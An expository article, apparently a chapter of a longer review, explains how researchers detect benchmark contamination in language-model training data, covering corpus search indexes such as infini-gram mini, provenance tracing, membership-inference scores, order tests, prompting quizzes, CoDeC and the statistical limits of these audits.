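*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the FM-index, a compressed structure common in genetics, to search whole web crawls. The index sorts the text's suffixes and stores the character that comes before each one. For "banana" with an end marker, $, those characters are a, n, n, b, $, a, a. Identical characters tend to cluster, which helps compression. The software can rebuild the text from the stored characters, so it doesn't need to keep the original.

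To find "ana", the software starts with the last letter and works backward. Three suffixes begin with "a", and "n" comes before two of them, so "na" occurs twice. An "a" comes before both of those, so "ana" also occurs twice. To save more space, the index stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and the software computes the others as needed.

| | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|
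| Index size compared with the text | About 6 times | 0.44 times |
| Time to count a 100-character phrase in the Pile | 13 milliseconds | 696 milliseconds |
| What it matches | Whole tokens | Any characters, including capitals exactly |
| Search for two phrases near each other | Yes | Impractical |

The last row matters for contamination because an auditor may want to find pages that contain both the bakery question and its answer. Infini-gram lets them search for the two together, by default within 100 tokens of each other. With infini-gram mini, they would have to search for the question and then read the matching pages for the answer. Counting the bakery question in DCLM would take about three seconds.

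### How much of 24 benchmarks is on the web

Xu and colleagues indexed the Pile, DCLM and the seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025, a total of 83 terabytes of text. The indexing took the equivalent of 99 days on one machine. They then searched the text for questions from 24 benchmarks, using a random sample of 1,000 questions from each test set that had more than that.

Their rule takes a stretch of 50 characters from the start of each word in the question, for as long as 50 characters remain. The score is the share of those stretches that occur anywhere in the corpus:

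η = stretches found / all stretches

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. The original bakery question has 14 stretches. If a website changed "Nadia" to "Maria", nine would no longer match, leaving η at 36%, so the question would be suspicious. If the site also changed "rolls" to "buns", η would be zero and the question would be clean.

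The percentages of dirty questions in the table come from the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, Infini-gram mini's public bulletin. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is an American school mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM | January 2025 crawl | May 2025 crawl | June 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
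| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| MBPP | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DCLM has higher contamination rates than a single crawl for many of the older benchmarks, probably because it selects good pages from a decade of crawls. Its 28.4% rate for MMLU is strong evidence that a developer who trains on filtered web text without decontaminating it will include many MMLU questions in the training data.

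The SQuAD figure means something different because, for reading tests, the researchers searched for the passage instead of the question. A dirty SQuAD entry therefore shows only that the corpus contains the Wikipedia text, not that it contains the question or the answer.

GSM8K's 74.2% rate in May should also be interpreted with caution. The rate was 0.7% in April and 7.3% in June, so the crawler may have picked up a copy of the dataset in May. The researchers traced most of January's GSM8K matches to one Hugging Face dataset that includes deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can spot errors. They did not publish a similar breakdown for May, so the copies found that month may also have wrong answers.

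For the Pile, DCLM and the January crawl, a language model sorted the dirty entries by what appeared around the match:

| What the corpus contains | Pile | DCLM | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

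The unrelated matches mostly involve very short questions. For example, the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" from a common-sense test also appears in a page of unrelated dialogue. The model was given only about 850 characters of each page, so it would have missed an answer further down. The figure in the third row may therefore be too high.

### Adding a benchmark to the bulletin

Anyone can submit a benchmark through a form on the bulletin's website. They enter their name and the benchmark's name, then either upload the questions or name a Hugging Face dataset and split. They also specify which field to search, usually the question or the reading passage. The software puts the benchmark in a queue and posts the result in the bulletin's community section.

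The bulletin is less useful for current models than for older ones. In August 2026, its newest column was the June 2025 crawl, although its developers had said they would keep adding new crawls. A benchmark written in 2026 would therefore appear uncontaminated in every crawl listed, even if a model released in autumn 2026 had trained on it.

A benchmark's creators may also not want to upload private questions to someone else's server. They can instead download the indexes, which infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* links to, and search them on their own machines. The DCLM index takes up 7.5 terabytes.

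### What else is in the corpora

An auditor who searches for test questions finds only what they thought to look for. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) combines a search engine with software that computes counts across a whole corpus, and reports 16 analyses run on ten corpora. The results now mainly describe older datasets, but they show how much a developer's description can leave out.

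About half the documents in RedPajama were exact duplicates, as were more than 60% of those in the Pile, whose creators had deliberately repeated some sources. Nearly 1% of the Pile's documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut a set of mathematics exercises to that length. The English part of mC4, a web corpus, contained an estimated 200 million email addresses.

To check for contamination, they searched four of the corpora for 82 test sets whose examples have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences. They counted an example as contaminated if all its parts appeared in one document. They call the result an upper bound on exact copying, since a page can contain both sentences without the correct label. They report that 67 of the test sets did not appear at all. RedPajama contained more than half the examples from eight of the other 15, including every example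 from COPA, a test of cause and effect.

Elazar and colleagues found no trace of WinoGrande, and infini-gram mini's rate for it is 0.0% in every column. Because these results come from two different rules applied to several corpora, widespread verbatim copying of WinoGrande is unlikely.

### From a model's answer back to its training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, start from what a model wrote and look for the same wording in its training data. For each response, the software:

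1. finds the longest run of words, starting from each point in the response, that occurs verbatim in the training data
2. keeps the runs that are longest and have the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response
3. fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary fits the prompt and the response.

In the first step, the software can use one lookup instead of trying every possible length, which would be slow. This works because when a phrase isn't in the corpus, its closest match is next to where the phrase would be in the sorted list. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. For OLMo 2 32B, it covers 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

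For example, an OLMo model solved a problem from AIME 2024, and OLMoTrace found a line of the model's working in the post-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. This is weak evidence of contamination, because the same line would appear in the solution to any problem with that step. The evidence would be much stronger if the matching document also contained the exam question.

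Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the model's output. The model may have learned the phrase from another page or assembled it from common words. OLMoTrace can also miss the source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did, because each new name breaks the match.

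### What a search leaves open

Even if the bakery question appears in a corpus, the model may not have learned the answer. The page might not include the answer, or later training might have erased it. Infini-gram's count of copies helps an auditor judge how likely the question is to have had a lasting effect on the model. However, the model may have been trained on more copies than the files contain if the developer repeated some documents.

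A search that finds no match for a benchmark task does not rule out a paraphrase of it in the training data. At most 1.8% of MBPP's tasks were dirty in any corpus on the bulletin. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 data by meaning and found duplicates of every MBPP task. The corpora differ, but the search method probably explains most of the gap.

For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, an auditor can search only public crawls, which are a rough substitute for the developer's filtered and partly private data. For example, Xu and colleagues' bulletin shows almost no contamination for SWE-bench Verified, even though the three models that OpenAI questioned could recite details of some of its tasks. Xu and colleagues searched web pages for the task descriptions but did not search the projects' code for the fixes.

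An open corpus can also be incomplete if the developer publishes the pretraining data but not the post-training data. For instance, outsiders could not have found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's post-training data if those data had not been published.

### Which releases are complete enough?

A thorough audit needs all the data from every training stage, in the version the developer used. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and a record of the data order also help. An auditor could use them to compare the checkpoints saved just before and just after the model was trained on the page with the bakery question. If the later checkpoint assigned the answer a much higher probability, while the probabilities for similar unseen questions barely changed, the model had probably learned from that page. Later checkpoints would show whether the increase lasted.

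Few releases come close to this.

| Release | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Yes, the Pile | Not applicable, since these are base models | Yes |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | Yes, with a public search index | Yes, in the same index | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Yes, as a reconstruction of the training mix | Yes | Yes |
| Olmicro (2026) | Yes | Not applicable, since these are base models | Yes, 1,707 of them |

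On 30 November, the Allen Institute released Olmicro, a set of small base models (models with no post-training) with up to 2.7 billion parameters (Wiggers, *Introducing Olmicro*, 2026). *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026) reports five checkpoints.

Pythia's developers trained all its models on the same text in the same order, and released tools to reconstruct that order. For Olmo 3, researchers can try to work out the training order from the code and training logs that *Olmo 3* includes. They may also have to build their own index to search the training data, because in June 2026 infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listed OLMo 2's data but not Olmo 3's. At seven bytes per token, an index of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be about 42 terabytes.

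It can be hard to get the version of a dataset that a model was trained on. Elazar and colleagues matched nine of their corpora with well-known models, and in six cases the model had trained on a different version or on private data that the corpus only imitated. For instance, RedPajama attempts to recreate the data behind Meta's first Llama model, so a question missing from RedPajama could still have been in Llama's training data. The Allen Institute puts a date in the names of some datasets, such as olmo-mix-1124, which helps auditors download the right version.

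Even a complete, dated release doesn't prove that the developer trained on those files and nothing else. To test this, an auditor could continue training from one checkpoint on the published data and see whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. Researchers are also developing cryptographic evidence of what data a model was trained on.

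## How do contamination tests work when the training data are secret?

Without the training data, an auditor has to look for traces of a benchmark in the model's behavior. There are several kinds of test for this, and they differ in the model access and supporting material they need.

| Test | What the auditor compares | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability scores | The probability of a text with a cutoff | Token probabilities | Texts of known status, to set the cutoff |
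| Order test | The published order of the questions with random orders | Token probabilities | A benchmark with its questions in random order |
| Prompting | The model's continuation of a test item with the original | Output text | Only the benchmark |
| LLM Dataset Inference | The benchmark with a reference set | Token probabilities | Similar texts that the model has not seen |
| CoDeC | Predictions with and without another item from the benchmark | Token probabilities | Other models' scores, to interpret the result |
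| Token-based audit | The same, using single output tokens | Output tokens | Recent texts as controls |

### Scores from token probabilities

Because training on a text makes its tokens more probable, the simplest membership score is their average log-probability, for which *PDR* (2026) gives this formula:

s(x) = (1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

The sum runs over all T tokens. The score is the model's loss with the sign reversed. The closer it is to zero, the more likely the model trained on the text.

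However, some text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. A page that repeats one line fifty times will have a low loss under almost any model. The compression-adjusted score divides the loss by the text's compressed size, measured with zlib, a standard compression program. The repetitive page compresses to very little, so dividing by that small size offsets its low loss.

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed a different correction, called Min-K%. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a text from the training data is less likely to contain them. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely k% of tokens in a text. The researchers tried several values and settled on k = 20.

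Suppose the sentence "Nadia buys 7 bags and gives away 15 rolls." is ten tokens long and was not in a model's training data. The model predicts most of the tokens well, but not the name or the number 15. The table compares this sentence with a more awkward ten-token sentence that was in the training data.

| Sentence | Token probabilities | Average log-probability | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery sentence, unseen | 0.01 for "Nadia" and "15", 0.8 for the other eight | −1.10 | −4.61 |
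| Awkward sentence, seen | 0.33 for all ten | −1.11 | −1.11 |

The average can't separate the two sentences, but Min-20%, which uses only the two least likely tokens, separates them clearly.

Researchers usually measure how well such a score works by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen text, counting a tie as half. If two training texts score −2 and −4 and two unseen texts score −3 and −5, the training text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

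Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on 394 old Wikipedia articles that the models had probably trained on and 394 about events too recent to be in the training data. Across five models, Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for loss and 0.65 for the compression-adjusted score. An AUC of 0.72 means that it misordered about 28% of pairs containing one old and one recent article. All the methods did better on longer texts and larger models. Min-K% did almost as well when ChatGPT had paraphrased the articles, which suggests that it was responding partly to their subject or age rather than to memorized wording.

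Min-K% also has trouble with ordinary prose. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that it tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data. A variant called Min-K%++, which *Gap-K%* (2026) sets out, compares each token with the alternatives at that point in the text:

z = (log p − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of the next token if the model sampled that token itself. If a hundred names were roughly equally likely at the start of the sentence, "Nadia" would have a low probability but a z close to zero, since the other names would be about as improbable. Min-K%++ then averages the lowest k% of the z values. To compute μ and σ, the auditor needs the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary, which companies with closed models generally don't provide.

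A positive result on any of these scores means the model assigns a text a higher probability than the auditor's cutoff. This is fairly weak evidence that a single test question was in the training data, because the question may be predictable for some other reason.

### The order test

Benchmark creators usually publish their questions in one file, and anyone who copies the file also copies the order of the questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this order to test for contamination. Despite the paper's title, the test requires gray-box access, because it uses the probability that the model assigns to a text.

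Suppose the bakery benchmark has 1,000 questions, and its creators shuffled them before publishing the file. A model that was not trained on the file should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than any other order. A model that was trained on it may have learned that a question about tulips follows the one about Nadia, which makes the published order more probable.

The auditor joins the questions into one long text and records its log-probability, then does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is:

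p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is just another random order, equally likely to take any rank. With 99 shuffles, the published order has a 1% chance of ranking first out of 100. So p is 0.01 if no shuffle beats it, and 0.05 if four do. An auditor who reports contamination only when p is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of models that were not trained on the file. This holds for any model, and the auditor doesn't need examples of text from inside and outside the training data to set a cutoff.

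Reaching a p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 shuffles, so Oren and colleagues developed a faster version of the test. They split the file into about 50 consecutive blocks and shuffle the questions within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffles from the log-probability of the published order. These differences should average zero for an unseen file, which a t-test can check. If 50 blocks had an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t would be 2 / (5/√50), or 2.83, and p about 0.003. The p-value is approximate because the t-test relies on having enough blocks.

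Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets. The faster test detected all seven sets inserted at least ten times, but none of the three inserted once. They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was p = 0.001 for Mistral on the easier part of ARC. They advise caution about this result, and in 31 tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that small about 3% of the time.

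The p-value is valid only if the questions are in random order. Many files group questions by topic or number them in sequence, and almost any model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the subject files in MMLU had a non-random order. They also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. A positive result would have exposed a problem with the file, since BioMedLM's training data could not have included the benchmarks.

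*MEGAVERSE* (2023) describes order tests on multilingual benchmarks and reports contamination (p < 0.001) in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, a reading test with several questions on each passage. If its file keeps those questions together, the small p-value may reflect the grouping rather than exposure to the benchmark.

When a benchmark's questions are in random order, a positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file itself, but it doesn't show how much the score rose. A negative result doesn't rule out that the model saw the questions one at a time through forums and homework sites, because those copies don't preserve the order. Benchmark creators can also prepare a test in advance. *DyePack* describes planting special items in a benchmark so that auditors can later calculate the exact false-positive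 rate from a model's answers alone.

### Asking the model to complete the test

An auditor with only black-box access to a model can still ask it to complete a test item. Golchin and Surdeanu developed a well-known version of this test, guided prompting, in 2023, and Ravaut and colleagues describe it in their survey. The auditor asks for the completion twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that names the dataset. If the completion is much closer to the original when the prompt names the dataset, the model has probably associated the text with that dataset.

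In a second version of the method, GPT-4 compares the guided completions with the originals. The auditor counts a dataset as contaminated if GPT-4 finds one exact match or two near-exact ones. Ravaut and colleagues report that this version identified contamination with 92% to 100% accuracy. By this test, GPT-4 itself was contaminated with the older language datasets AG News, WNLI and XSum.

Asking a model to complete a benchmark item can fail to reveal contamination because post-training may make the model less likely to recite text. Another method by Golchin and Surdeanu avoids this problem with a quiz, in which the model has to pick the original item from a list that also includes three paraphrases by GPT-4 and a "none" option. The quiz found more contamination than guided prompting did, though a model might also pick the original because it reads more naturally than the paraphrases.

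Other researchers have used different quizzes:

- Samuel and colleagues gave models one item from a dataset and asked which of four others came next in the file. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 were each right more than 80% of the time.
- Deng and colleagues hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions and asked models to fill it in. OpenAI's models reproduced the exact wording for more than half of the questions.

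A long, exact completion is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training. OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this method on SWE-bench Verified. Completions of short or formulaic items are weaker evidence. If an MMLU question has the options 10, 20 and 40, a model could easily guess that the missing one is 30.

### Pooling weak signals over a dataset

A score only slightly better than chance on one text can still be informative when combined across a thousand texts. LLM Dataset Inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this to test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset.

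Suppose a membership score averages 0.1 standard deviations higher for seen texts than for unseen ones. Given one text of each kind, the score ranks the seen one higher only about 53% of the time (an AUC of 0.53). But the difference between the averages of two sets of n texts has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. With 100 texts in each set, the standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the difference itself. With 2,000 in each, it is 0.03, and a difference of 0.1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

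Maini and colleagues combine several membership scores into one. The auditor uses part of the suspect dataset and part of a reference set to learn how to weight each score, then calculates the combined score for the remaining texts and runs a statistical test for a difference between the two sets.

The reference set is the difficult part. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) points out that it must come from the same distribution as the suspect texts. The creators of the bakery benchmark could arrange this by writing 4,000 questions, publishing a random half and keeping the rest secret. Few benchmark creators have done this, and questions that somebody else wrote a year later might differ in style or difficulty. The test would then detect that difference even if the model had seen neither set.

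If the reference set is sound, a positive result is good evidence that the model trained on the dataset, or at least on much of it. It doesn't identify which questions were in the training data.

### CoDeC: does another example help?

Zawalski and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, developed CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which needs no reference set. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict a text better after reading similar texts in its prompt.

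For each item in a benchmark, the auditor:

1. records the average log-probability of the item's tokens
2. puts another random item from the same benchmark in front of it and measures the same tokens again
3. subtracts the first figure from the second to get Δ.

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative, meaning that the example made the model less confident.

Suppose the auditor puts a question about cinema tickets before the bakery question about Nadia. A model that has never seen the benchmark can learn from the added question that these items are short stories with small numbers and a final question. Its average log-probability for the bakery question might rise from −1.5 to −1.3, giving a Δ of +0.2. A model that has memorized the bakery question already predicts it well, so the example helps little, and the extra text disrupts its recall. Its average might fall from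 −0.3 to −0.5, giving a Δ of −0.2. If Δ is negative for 850 of the 1,000 questions, the score is 85%.

Zawalski and colleagues give some evidence for this explanation. When they trained a small model on GSM8K, it began to rely heavily on a few tokens within each problem and made almost no use of the example placed before it. They also found that adding examples to the prompt changed a model's confidence much as a little further training did. Both the added examples and the training improved predictions on unseen data, but even small training updates could worsen predictions on data the model had already learned.

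CoDeC was tested on 13 models with public training data and up to 56 billion parameters, with a single score for each dataset. Its AUC for separating seen from unseen datasets was 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the compression-adjusted score, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for loss.

#### What a high score means

A high CoDeC score shows that a model is very familiar with a kind of text, but not that it trained on particular questions. When the researchers trained a model on some MMLU questions, its score also became high on MMLU questions it had not seen. OLMo 7B's scores on its training datasets were close to their final level after about 2% of its training. By then it could have seen only a small part of the data, so most of the sampled texts were probably still new to it.

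Zawalski and colleagues accept this and consider it useful, since training on close imitations of a benchmark can also inflate a model's benchmark score. They treat contamination scores above 80% as a warning, scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination, and scores in between as ambiguous. They also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because varied datasets tend to produce higher contamination scores even when no model has seen them.

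The researchers then scored more than 40 recent models on popular benchmarks. Most scored well below 80%. The exceptions included Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, at 84% on AIME 2024, and Mistral's Devstral Small, at 82% on AIME 2025. Each of those exams has 30 problems, so the standard error is about 7 points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored over 99% on every dataset. The researchers attribute this to heavy training for chat, since the model tended to end the text and start a conversation.

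The Qwen2.5 results are more informative because Alibaba reports that those models' training data included GSM8K's training questions but not questions that overlapped heavily with the test set.

| Model | Score on GSM8K training questions | Score on GSM8K test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45% | 11% |

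CoDeC separated the two sets of questions for every model, even though the sets are very similar. But the largest model scored only 45% on questions that Alibaba had deliberately included in its training data, well inside the range that is supposed to indicate no contamination. A low score from a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on a benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models depend less on memorized text.

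### An audit that needs only output tokens

Companies increasingly restrict access to token probabilities, so CoDeC can't be used on many commercial models. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of it that needs only the model's next token.

The auditor gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether the next token it writes is the correct one. They then repeat this with similar texts from the same dataset in front. At most positions, the extra text makes no difference. Where it does, it either corrects a wrong prediction or spoils a right one. The contamination score is the share of these changes that are harmful:

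S = predictions spoiled / (predictions spoiled + predictions corrected)

For one patent description in the training data of a small Pythia model, the extra text made 11 correct predictions wrong and 2 wrong predictions right, so S is 11/13, or 0.85. For a newer patent that the model had not seen, it made 1 correct prediction wrong and 10 wrong predictions right, so S is 1/11, or 0.09.

Only about 10% of positions change at all, and checking every position would take many calls to the model, so Lau and colleagues check at most 16 per text. They choose positions where the preceding words also occur in the extra text, because the extra text is more likely to affect the prediction there. For context, they use the beginnings of the three most similar texts in the dataset. With two calls per position, 100 texts take at most 3,200 calls.

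They compared this method with others on 11 open models with known training data. The table gives the average AUC for classifying whole datasets and single texts.

| Method | Access | Whole datasets | Single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Output tokens | 0.952 | 0.780 |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | 0.961 | 0.856 |
| Compression-adjusted loss | Token probabilities | 0.759 | 0.771 |
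| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 0.599 | 0.580 |
| Loss | Token probabilities | 0.585 | 0.589 |

The new method nearly matches CoDeC on whole datasets while using much less information. It is clearly worse on single texts, so it is better suited to auditing a benchmark than to checking a particular question.

The unseen datasets in this comparison were newer than the seen ones, so a test might partly detect a dataset's age instead of the model's exposure to it. To rule this out, the researchers also fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets. Their method's AUC fell to 0.858, while CoDeC's was 0.951. Both methods therefore respond to exposure, although fine-tuning on a few datasets leaves a more concentrated trace than pretraining does.

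#### Results on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then audited five commercial models for at most $133 in total. They used prefill, which lets a user write the start of the model's reply, so that the model continues a text instead of answering a message. For comparison, they included AIME problems and Reddit posts from 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen. The table shows some of the contamination scores.

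| Model | Wikipedia | MMLU | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 (control) | Reddit 2026 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | No changes | No changes | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.16 | No changes | No changes | 0.00 |

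The researchers do not treat the Claude results as evidence. Even with prefill, about 93% of Claude's replies without the extra text answered as an assistant instead of continuing the document, and Claude produced the correct token at only about 1% of positions. The scores mostly reflect when Claude stopped acting as an assistant. On MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored a perfect 1.00, but this came from three changed predictions in a single text.

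For Kimi and the two DeepSeek models, the scores on Wikipedia were close to those on the Reddit posts from 2026. All three models almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, so the audit failed to detect exposure where it should have been easiest to find. Their low MMLU scores therefore don't rule out contamination.

Lau and colleagues suggest that capable models already predict familiar text so well that the extra context changes few predictions, leaving little to measure. They note that the makers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not published training cutoffs, so those models may have seen some of the control texts. They call the audits exploratory and say that such evidence alone cannot prove that a company trained on particular data. The audits may also be hard to repeat on newer models because some providers have withdrawn the prefill feature.

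## How far can tests on secret training data be trusted?

To check whether a contamination test works, researchers need some texts that a model trained on and some that it didn't. When the corpus is secret, the easiest source of unseen text is anything written after the model's training cutoff. But a 2023 article mentions newer people and events than a 2016 article does, and an older model will assign them low probability whether or not it trained on similar articles. A test can therefore seem to detect whether the model trained on a text when it is mostly detecting when the text was written.

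### Matching the dates

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much the date matters. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training corpus, the Pile, has a test portion the models never saw. Three of the five membership scores they tried were loss, compression-adjusted loss and Min-K%. The fourth compares the model's loss on a text with its loss on slightly altered copies, and the fifth compares the model's loss with another model's loss on the same text.

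When seen and unseen texts came from the same sources and period, every score had an AUC below 0.6 on every kind of text except GitHub code. The researchers then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onward. The table shows the AUC for the largest model.

| Score | Unseen articles from the same period | Newer unseen articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
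| Compression-adjusted loss | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Comparison with altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Comparison with another model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model and the scores were the same in both columns, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of unseen articles.

The low figures in the first column have two likely causes. First, pretraining usually goes through most of the corpus only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. Duan and colleagues found that the scores worked better on models trained repeatedly on the same data, so a benchmark leaked into a small, repeated post-training set should be easier to detect. Second, unseen text overlaps with the training data. On average, over 30% of the seven-word runs in the Pile's unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer articles.

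The scores also depend on exact wording. When the researchers replaced one token of a training text with a random one, the scores nearly always classified the altered text as unseen. An auditor looking for leaked test questions would want to catch such near-copies.

Stronger tests do somewhat better. Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models to learn how a model behaves with and without a given text, as described in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. This worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could hardly afford to do the same for a leading model. Testing many documents together is cheaper, and Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when auditors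 do this.

### Classifiers that never query the model

If seen and unseen texts differ enough, an auditor can tell them apart without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. Their "blind" classifiers used only the text and beat the best published test that had access to a model on all eight collections.

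One of these collections was the set of old and new Wikipedia articles on which Shi and colleagues had evaluated Min-K%. The best published test identified 43.2% of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. A rule that only checked whether every date in the article was before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on which words appeared identified 94.7%.

Choosing texts closer together in time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For research papers from just before and just after a cutoff at the end of February 2023, the best published test identified 2.5% of the seen papers while wrongly flagging 1% of the unseen ones. Das and colleagues identified 2.7% by looking for a few telltale words. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a marker from one conference's template.

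The published tests may still detect some exposure, but these results mean that high scores on these collections are not evidence that they do. An auditor can check for the same problem by training a classifier to distinguish the suspect benchmark from the proposed reference set using only their text. If the classifier can separate the two, a difference in the model's behavior on them may have nothing to do with its training.

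### The unknown false-positive rate

An auditor who claims that a developer trained on a benchmark should be able to state the test's false-positive rate, which is the probability that it would flag a model trained in the same way but without the benchmark. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that ordinary membership inference cannot establish this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require training that other model, probably many times. An outsider doesn't have the data or the training method, and even the developer would find the training prohibitively expensive.

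Auditors usually measure how often the test flags other texts that the model has not seen. This can be very different from the true false-positive rate for a particular text, which is how often the test would flag it across training runs that excluded it. Suppose that half of all training runs without the bakery question would, by chance, produce a model for which it is unusually easy, while every other unseen question is always hard. The true false-positive rate for the bakery question is 50%, but a check on the other questions would put it at zero.

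An auditor can choose the comparison texts more carefully by taking them from just before and just after the cutoff, but the result then covers only that narrow period. The developer may also have last crawled the relevant website a year before the cutoff, in which case neither set was in the training data.

LLM Dataset Inference suggests using unpublished drafts as a reference set, which avoids the problem of dates. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability than the Osborne version, because it had trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter.

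This objection is stronger in a copyright case, where a court may need to know whether a company copied the book itself, than in a contamination audit. A reader of benchmark scores has reason to worry if the model learned the test questions from a forum, even if it never trained on the benchmark file. The problem of differing texts still applies equally to both.

#### Evidence with a known error rate

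Zhang, Das and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem.

The first is a random canary. A benchmark's creator could pick a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the file. After a model comes out, they measure its loss on that number and on all the other possible numbers, or on a large random sample of them. If the model didn't train on the file, the true number is no more likely to have a low loss than any other. In general, if the creator reports contamination only when the true number ranks among the k lowest of N possibilities, then:

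false-positive rate ≤ k / N

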